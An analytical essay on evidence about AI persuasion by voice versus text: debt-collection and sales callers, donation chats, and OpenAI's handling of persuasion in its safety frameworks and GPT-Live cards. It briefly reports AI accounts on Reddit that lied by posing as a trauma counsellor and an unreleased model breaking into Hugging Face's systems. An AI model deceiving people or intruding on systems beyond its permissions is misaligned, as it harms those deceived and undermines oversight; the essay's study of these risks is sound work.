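Some of the human advantage had little to do with persuasion. Human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often on the first day and left shorter gaps between calls. Choi and colleagues' estimates imply that the timing of calls and follow-ups might explain about 3 of the 9 points. Human callers were also more likely to phone a borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents or colleagues. But from April 2022 the company allowed no calls to these contacts before day 5, and the AI still collected 9.4 points less by day 4.

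The first call that each borrower answered lasted an average of 28 seconds with the AI and 47 seconds with a person. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, so immediate hang-ups don't explain the shorter calls. About 44% promised the AI that they would pay, compared with about 65% who promised a person. Those who promised a person were also 20 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who promised the AI.

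Choi and colleagues think that a promise to a machine may feel less binding than a promise to a person. This is plausible, because breaking a promise to a recording doesn't let anyone down. But the data can't prove it, since people who make promises differ from people who don't.

The AI may also have collected less because it was bad at conversation. In 22% of its calls, it ended the call after a long silence. The company upgraded it five times, mainly to improve how well it recognised and understood speech. The improvement between August and October 2021 raised collections by 3 points by day 5, a quarter of the average gap. A current speech-to-speech model might close much more of the gap, but better speech recognition won't help if borrowers feel less obliged to a machine.

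Four days of AI calls also seem to have had a lasting effect on repayment. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues compared this with two weaker kinds of human contact, first calls at the weekend and first calls by inexperienced staff. These collected 1.5 and 1.1 points less on the first day, but the loss soon disappeared, which suggests that being called by a machine puts borrowers off in a way that weaker human contact does not.

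This comparison is less convincing than it looks. The AI's 9-point loss on the first day left a gap of 0.7 points a year later. If a weekend call did lasting harm in the same proportion, the gap after a year would be about 0.1 points, probably too small to detect even in a study this large. Choi and colleagues also caution that a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same damage.

### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

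An earlier experiment can separate the effect of how well a machine talks from the effect of what people think of machines. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls were highly structured, and according to Choi and colleagues, the offer was an attractive loan renewal. Before the conversation, the chatbot told some customers that it was a machine.

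When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing early that it was a chatbot cut its sales by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers, although its script and voice hadn't changed.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The calls became much shorter, but Luo and colleagues found that hang-ups didn't explain the result. Disclosure did less harm when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

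This supports the idea that some of the debt collectors' advantage came from being human. It also suggests that the type of request matters, since scripted bots did well when they offered people a loan they might want but badly when they asked people to repay one.

Disclosing that the caller is a chatbot can have a much smaller effect. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes an experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers with offers of work. Disclosure at the start reduced the probability of a response by only about 11%. Interjections and filler words made drivers about 10% more likely to say they would accept an order, and still helped when the chatbot disclosed what it was. The effect of disclosure may be smaller because people have become more used to machines since the sales experiment, but drivers looking for work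 also have a good reason to listen to any caller.

Disclosure can even make an AI more persuasive. In the typed conversations that Tomaino studied, people who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino reports that this advantage shrank when people heard that the AI could be persuaded, or when they had the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

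These results don't have to conflict. Tomaino's participants had agreed to a conversation and were discussing questions such as when to exercise, so listening quietly was easiest, whereas on a sales call it is easiest to say no. Not bothering to argue with a machine could make people more open to its opinion without making them willing to buy from it. To test this, an experiment would have to vary both disclosure and the size of the request.

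### Newer callers

Later experiments with automated calls have mostly compared one machine voice with another. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls and found no voice that worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones both did better than a flirtatious one. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect. Its gender mattered only in combination with its tone, which is consistent with the political phone calls, where male and female voices were about equally persuasive. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and the day of the week, and with so many combinations some of the differences could be chance. Still, the effect of tone shows that delivery can change what people do on a real call.

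There is less evidence on callers that use language models. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a speech pipeline that followed a playbook drawn from recordings of the best human agents. In blind tests on 22 criteria, the system came close to human performance in the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuasion. The tests measured call quality, so they don't show how many sales the system would have lost.

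Language-model voice agents have done well when the other person wants the conversation to succeed. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2026), applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, apparently because the AI's interviews were more consistent and collected more relevant information. The applicants weren't being asked to give anything up, so the result is weak evidence about debt collection or sales calls. But it is some evidence against the idea that people refuse to engage with any machine that speaks.

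### A typed appeal for Save the Children

The typed appeal comes from the debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The 2,888 participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something non-political. The study found that Claude raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The 95% confidence interval for their effect was 1.5 to 11.6 pence, compared with 16.6 to 26.0 pence for the AI's. The AI got more people to donate, and its donors gave larger amounts.

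Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that this overstates what AI can do, because giving away part of a £1 bonus may be very different from an ordinary donation. AppcoUK's figures support the objection, since its donors had given an average of about £36.50 each. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier appeal had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

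### Why the contrast doesn't measure the effect of voice

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect whether someone hands over money.

| | Debt calls | Sales calls | Donation chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Repay an overdue debt | Accept a loan renewal | Give part of a £1 bonus |
| Consent | The company called without asking | The company called without asking | Paid volunteers agreed to take part |
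| Disclosure | The voice was obviously synthetic | Varied at random | Nobody was told |
| Relationship | A lender that could damage the borrower's credit record | A company they already used | A stranger |
| System | Scripted caller from 2021 and 2022 | Scripted caller from 2019 or earlier | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Leaving | They could hang up at any time, but the lender would call again | They could hang up at any time | They could leave after two exchanges |

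Being able to hang up matters particularly when an AI persuades by supplying information. The donation chats lasted a median of ten minutes, while the debt caller had an average of 28 seconds. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is enough for about 70 words between the caller and the borrower, too few for any model to deliver dozens of facts.

Even if all these differences disappeared, comparing the AI's deficit on the phone with its lead in text wouldn't isolate what voice does to an AI. Both studies compare a machine with people, and people's persuasiveness changes with the medium too:

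$$(A_{\text{voice}} - H_{\text{voice}}) - (A_{\text{text}} - H_{\text{text}}) = (A_{\text{voice}} - A_{\text{text}}) - (H_{\text{voice}} - H_{\text{text}})$$

Here $A$ is the AI's effect and $H$ is the human persuaders' effect. The left side is the change in the AI's lead over people. Only the first bracket on the right is the effect of voice on the AI.

Speaking could make the AI more persuasive and still lose it its lead over canvassers, if canvassers gained more from speaking. Suppose the AI raised 26 pence by speaking instead of 21 by text, and canvassers raised 27 pence instead of 7 (the spoken figures are invented). The AI would then trail by 1 pence instead of leading by 14. Canvassers might well gain that much more than the AI, since their job is normally to talk to people. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Laudenbach and Siegel in which phone calls from bank staff got more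 late borrowers to pay than letters did, and staff with likeable voices did especially well.

Measuring both brackets would take an experiment in which the AI and the canvassers each made the same appeal by phone and by text, with the same disclosure.

### Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Even a perfect laboratory comparison might not predict how people respond when a campaign or company contacts them without their having signed up for a study. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive success in experiments hasn't carried over to politics or social media. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. None of the five covert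 influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations drew much engagement from real audiences.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion on "easy mode". Participants have agreed to pay attention to a long conversation, and they may not hold their views very strongly. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people to listen.

The election results are weak evidence about chatbots. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and ads are one-way messages, the format in which AI lost its advantage in Tomaino's experiments. The texting campaign is more relevant, but its low response rate doesn't show that the chatbot was unpersuasive. Suppose it moved everyone who replied by 10 points, about as much as chatbots have in experiments. The average shift across all the voters it contacted would still be only

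$$0.017 \times 10 = 0.17 \text{ points}$$

That would be invisible in an election result. The campaign's experience therefore fits a very persuasive chatbot about as well as a useless one.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can change minds, but thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part and will limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because reaching people is still expensive, even though an AI conversation costs almost nothing.

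The best reply to Tadepalli is that AI has persuaded people outside experiments when they already had a reason to listen. In the early sales calls, the undisclosed bot sold to real customers as well as proficient workers did. More recently, in *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to see a sales chatbot called Javo, a chatbot based on a general-purpose model, or no chatbot. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot (95% interval 5.1 to 14.9). On 20 sites with human staff, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, and some of the extra sales may have come from helping people find what they already wanted.

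Linch describes a case in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts changed more minds than 98% of the forum's users. They also lied freely, for instance by posing as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the deception made the test more realistic, because people who misuse AI will lie too. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to this result, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional.

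Tadepalli deliberately leaves out commercial persuasion, so the sales results don't refute the claim about politics. But they suggest that a laboratory score is better treated as an estimate of what happens once a conversation has started. How often one starts depends on the product. Borrowers answered only about 14% of the debt collector's AI calls, while someone who opens a voice assistant to ask about a loan or an election has already chosen to listen. A text score from long, voluntary chats is likely to be a worse guide to cold calls than to a voice assistant, even if the same model runs both.

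## What safety documents for later voice products say about persuasion

In 2024, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's voice changed listeners' political preferences. It has since released several more capable voice models, but its July 2026 safety card for GPT-Live, which it introduced as ChatGPT's default voice model, does not report a repeat of that test. By then OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI may have run tests that it never published, so outsiders can't tell what it knows about the later models' persuasiveness.

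### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, no longer includes persuasion among its "tracked categories", which are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits to testing major new models in these three areas, and a model that reaches the "high" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release.

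OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Its recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The ratings that GPT-4o's text and voice received no longer exist, so OpenAI couldn't place a newer voice on the same scale even if it repeated the experiment exactly.

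OpenAI explains this partly by saying that it handles persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views, and the company investigates misuse such as influence operations. OpenAI also thinks many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and supports technical standards and state laws on labelling where content came from. Such labels could help someone who receives a faked recording of a politician, but they would do little for someone talking to a voice assistant, who already knows that it's an AI.

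OpenAI also says that persuasion doesn't meet the five criteria for a tracked category, but it doesn't specify which ones persuasion fails. The right-hand column below gives one way of judging persuasion against them.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Persuasion by a voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Mass phone fraud and election interference are possible paths |
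| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Experiments can measure changes of opinion, but converting points on a scale into deaths or dollars is guesswork |
| Severe | A plausible threat of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably the hardest criterion to meet |
| Net new | Nobody could do it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Cheap one-to-one conversation with millions of people arguably qualifies |
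| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Changes of opinion tend to fade, but a stolen payment or an election result can be hard to reverse |

On this reading, the decision depends mostly on severity. But the 2023 framework also covered only catastrophic harm, on a similar scale, and it included persuasion. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind about how much damage persuasion could do, or about whether a pre-release test is the right way to prevent it, without publishing the evidence behind the change.

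Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the explanation unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of AI persuasion but thinks OpenAI must still do its part. The post points to the old "critical" level, at which a model could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Such a model would be dangerous however its output was labeled. Mowshowitz also quotes an assessment by OpenAI's model o3, which recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a "research category".

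That recommendation is reasonable, because research categories are for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, including some that nobody can yet measure rigorously. OpenAI promises to improve measurement of these capabilities and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Someone could agree that today's models are far from capable of catastrophic persuasion and still want the company to keep measuring persuasion. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", but its examples are emotional well-being and bias, which are different from how much a model changes people's opinions.

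Among the research categories, persuasion appears only as part of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI's definition of that category includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. This would cover a convincing phone call to a company's help desk, but not a convincing argument about taxes.

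Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. OpenAI's next framework could change this again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The immediate concern was cybersecurity. As of 6 December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement.

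### When a new voice would need a new test

If OpenAI restored persuasion as a tracked category, the current rules could be read either way on whether adding a voice to a text model it had already tested would require another test.

OpenAI applies the framework to any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the earlier test report no longer reasonably applies. Adding live speech could easily be such a change. But when OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the "high" level, the new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, is one way to turn a text model into a voice model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

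The exception for fine-tuned models suits persuasion poorly, because testing a model on listeners is the main way to learn whether a voice has made it more persuasive. Without such a test, the company would have little reason to suspect an increase, and so little reason to run one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Fortune reported.

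Another, more cautious OpenAI rule treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. Under this rule, a text persuasion score of 10 points would mean that the model can move people by at least that much under favourable conditions. It wouldn't establish the effect of a voice version, which could be smaller or larger.

### The voice models of 2026

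On 7 May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 through its API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. The announcement, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), gives results for reasoning about audio and following instructions, but none for persuasion. Its safety section covers automatic classifiers that can halt a harmful conversation, a ban on using the output for spam or deception, and a rule that developers must tell people they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

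Several of the new features could plausibly affect persuasion. Developers have more control over the model's tone and can make it sound calm, empathetic or upbeat. The model can also keep track of four times as much conversation as before. OpenAI suggests that visitors to the page ask the model to deliver some good news with quiet confidence and then again with more excitement. This is nearly the experiment that GPT-4o's red teamers had reason to want, but it doesn't include a measurement of how the listener responds.

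The disclosure rule may be the most important safeguard here, but its effect is hard to predict. Knowing they were dealing with an AI made people harder to persuade in some experiments and easier to persuade in others. Fraudsters are also unlikely to follow the rule.

GPT-Live came two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-Live-1 for paying ChatGPT users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else. OpenAI reports no experiment in which either model tried to change someone's opinion, in speech or in text.

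OpenAI did include "scams and manipulation" among the subjects for its red teamers. They worked in several languages and tested the models without the outer layer of monitoring that protects ordinary users. OpenAI gives no figures for this work. It used the early findings to focus its efforts on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and found that the models already followed its policies in some others, such as voice cloning. It doesn't say which group manipulation belonged to. Red teaming can show whether a model will read a scam script aloud in a frightened voice, but measuring how many people would believe it requires a test with listeners.

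The table summarises what OpenAI had published in these documents as of 6 December 2026, with the 2024 test for comparison.

| Document | Persuasion or manipulation test | Modality | Comparison | Reliance on a text model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o card, August 2024 | Experiments that measured changes in people's views | Text and voice | Professional articles for text, human speakers for voice | None, since voice had its own rating |
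| GPT-Realtime-2 announcement, May 2026 | No published test found | – | – | None stated |
| GPT-Live card, July 2026 | Red teaming on scams and manipulation, without figures; no published test of persuasive effect found | Not specified for manipulation | None given | None stated for persuasion, but OpenAI used a text model's results to rule out another risk |

The July card describes GPT-Live as part of ChatGPT, where people choose to start a conversation. In September, OpenAI opened the model to developers and added custom voices and support for telephone calls, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Both additions matter for persuasion because a company could pick a voice to suit its customers and could phone people who never asked to talk to an AI. Those uses differ enough from a ChatGPT conversation that even a good persuasion test in July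 wouldn't have covered them.

OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and to developers in November. It can pass complex work to a back-end model of the developer's choice without interrupting the conversation, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI therefore can't test every combination of voice and reasoning model that developers might build. The July card has no persuasion test, but GPT-Live-1.1 has a separate safety card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so it may have been tested for persuasion.

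Other companies' voice products need to be checked separately. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro used only text, so they don't show whether Google separately tested the models behind its live audio products. OpenAI's record doesn't show whether Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Amazon tested their voice products for persuasion.

### What OpenAI did measure in GPT-Live

OpenAI built new tests for GPT-Live around the ways people use voice. One covers emotional reliance, which is relevant to the worry that depending on a voice could make someone easier to influence. OpenAI compared the new models with those behind Advanced Voice Mode, the previous voice product, and gave higher scores to safer responses.

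| Test prompts | Models compared | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from real users | Full-size | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Recordings from real users | Mini | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic speech | Full-size | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic speech | Mini | 0.72 | 0.89 |

GPT-Live did much better on the synthetic prompts, which OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted to speech, but no better on the recordings from real users. On those recordings, emotional reliance was the only one of six categories in which the full-size model's score fell, and it was the lowest-scoring category for both new models.

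OpenAI notes that the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 isn't statistically significant. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but the lack of significance puts a rough limit on it. If each response simply passed or failed and OpenAI used the usual 5% test, then with $n$ prompts

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{n}} > 0.06, \quad\text{so}\quad n < 270$$

With so few prompts, the margin of error would be at least 6 percentage points, so the data would be about equally consistent with no change and a drop of 12 points.

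The result also looks worse given how OpenAI chose the prompts. It built these tests around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode hadn't yet given ideal answers. This favours the new models, because a new model of the same overall quality would probably have different weak spots and so score higher on these prompts. Despite this advantage, GPT-Live didn't improve on emotional reliance in real conversations.

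OpenAI sensibly explains the gap between the two sets of prompts by noting that real conversations are often more ambiguous and have longer histories, and that some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers. Good results on clear, purpose-written prompts may therefore not carry over to real conversations. Results from persuasion tests may not carry over either, because most of these tests use a single short conversation on a topic the researchers chose.

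It's also unclear how much the test on real recordings depended on sound. OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating the model's responses, and it doesn't say whether the model heard the recording or received only the transcript. Either way, the scores describe what the model said, not whether users became more reliant on it, let alone easier to persuade.

OpenAI relied partly on comparisons with other models to assess the risks it still tracks. It skipped the tests for AI self-improvement because GPT-Live had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's text models, on several measures of intelligence. That is reasonable for self-improvement, since a model that is worse at reasoning will probably be worse at AI research.

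The same shortcut wouldn't work for persuasion. In the debater experiments, shorter, slower replies made the AI less persuasive without making it less intelligent. Delivery might also make a model more persuasive, so a voice model could be more persuasive than a more intelligent text model.

GPT-Live also delegates harder questions to another model. OpenAI ran the safety tests above with delegation switched on, to match how people use the product. Its finding that GPT-Live couldn't plausibly reach the "high" level in any tracked category applies to the model without delegation. For delegated work, OpenAI relies on the safeguards of the model that does it. A persuasion score for either model alone wouldn't measure what the two can do together.

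### Manipulation in OpenAI's framework for the EU

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, as one of four "systemic" risks. The other three are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI published the document on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act.

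OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. These examples are all campaigns, so the definition is narrower than what researchers usually study as manipulation. A voice assistant that pressured one lonely user into a bad investment would be manipulative but probably wouldn't count as a systemic risk.

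The framework's bar for harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which persuasion failed to meet in 2025. It includes a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, compared with thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, in the Preparedness Framework. Phone fraud could cause $1 billion in losses if automated calls took $500 from each of two million people, although it's debatable whether those calls would count as a single incident.

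OpenAI does much less to assess manipulation than the other three risks. For each of those, it has three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has published no tiers for manipulation and doesn't yet make such estimates. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring a model after release may be a better response than testing it beforehand.

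Immaturity can't fully explain the lack of tiers for manipulation, since OpenAI published tiers for loss of control while describing most of them as exploratory. OpenAI could also have built on the 2023 framework, which had four levels of persuasion, and on the experiments it ran to place GPT-4o on those levels.

The framework has no separate provisions for voice. Some of its general rules could lead to a new assessment when OpenAI adds speech to a model, because the company promises to update its report on a model covered by the EU's rules if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk. But the framework covers only models that meet certain legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power. It isn't clear whether a small voice model such as GPT-Live-1 mini would qualify on its own.

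### Can a developer reasonably rely on text results?

OpenAI hasn't argued in these documents that text persuasion results cover its voice products. It may not have current text results, since it said in 2025 that it would stop specifically evaluating persuasion. Recent text scores for its models come largely from outside researchers, such as the teams that tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Still, a developer could make a decent case for applying text scores to voice products.

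Companies sometimes let one test cover closely related products. In the safety card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) treats the model's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model set to use more computing power. It is reasonable not to repeat every test for every setting. The same reasoning could apply to a voice product that runs on a tested text model, since the arguments it can come up with should be much the same.

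Applying a text score to a voice product might even be the cautious choice. Speech usually delivers less information than text, and GPT-4o's voice was less persuasive than human speakers in 2024. If voice mostly reduces the persuasive effect, a developer that relies on the text score will overestimate the risk.

Testing persuasion on people is also slow because thousands of participants must each have a conversation, while a computer can grade thousands of refusals overnight. OpenAI wants evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and it launched GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1 within about five months.

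This case assumes that text results carry over to voice, which is what a voice test would check. OpenAI makes an exception to its rule for GPT-5.5 Pro, which it tests separately where the different setting could materially change a risk. A change from reading to listening is at least as likely to matter for persuasion as extra computing power is to matter for other risks. There is also less reason to apply a text model's results to GPT-Live than to GPT-5.5 Pro, because OpenAI describes GPT-Live as a new generation of voice models, not as GPT-5.5 with a voice. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's text and speech separately even though one model produced both.

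There is also too little evidence to be confident that a text score would overstate a voice product's persuasiveness rather than understate it. Frantzi and colleagues say that little research has compared how persuasive voice and text agents are. The argument from information is strongest for political opinions and applies much less to whether a voice could hurry someone into a payment.

Cost is a weaker excuse than it sounds. An experiment with 1,700 people in each of two groups could rule out a difference of more than about 2 points between voice and text, under the assumptions used earlier. Paying all 3,400 participants $15 an hour for 20 minutes would cost

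$$3{,}400 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \$15 = \$17{,}000$$

Recruitment fees, staff and the model would add to that, but the total would still be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Time is the more serious obstacle, though a company wouldn't have to repeat the whole experiment for every minor update.

OpenAI has a stronger case for preferring monitoring, because laboratory studies can't show how often people will use a voice model to run a scam or a political campaign, and the company can look for both in real use. During a GPT-Live conversation, automated checks can steer the model, interrupt it with a spoken warning or end the call. However, these checks screen for unsafe content, and a persuasive conversation may not contain any. An accurate, friendly argument for one side of a referendum could pass every check, even if a campaign were making the same call to a million people.

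Monitoring also counts attempts without measuring their effect. Suppose OpenAI discovers that a campaign has used its voice model to hold 100,000 political conversations. The monitoring data would look the same whether each conversation moved the listener by 2 points or by 10, so OpenAI would still need an experiment to judge how much harm it had found.
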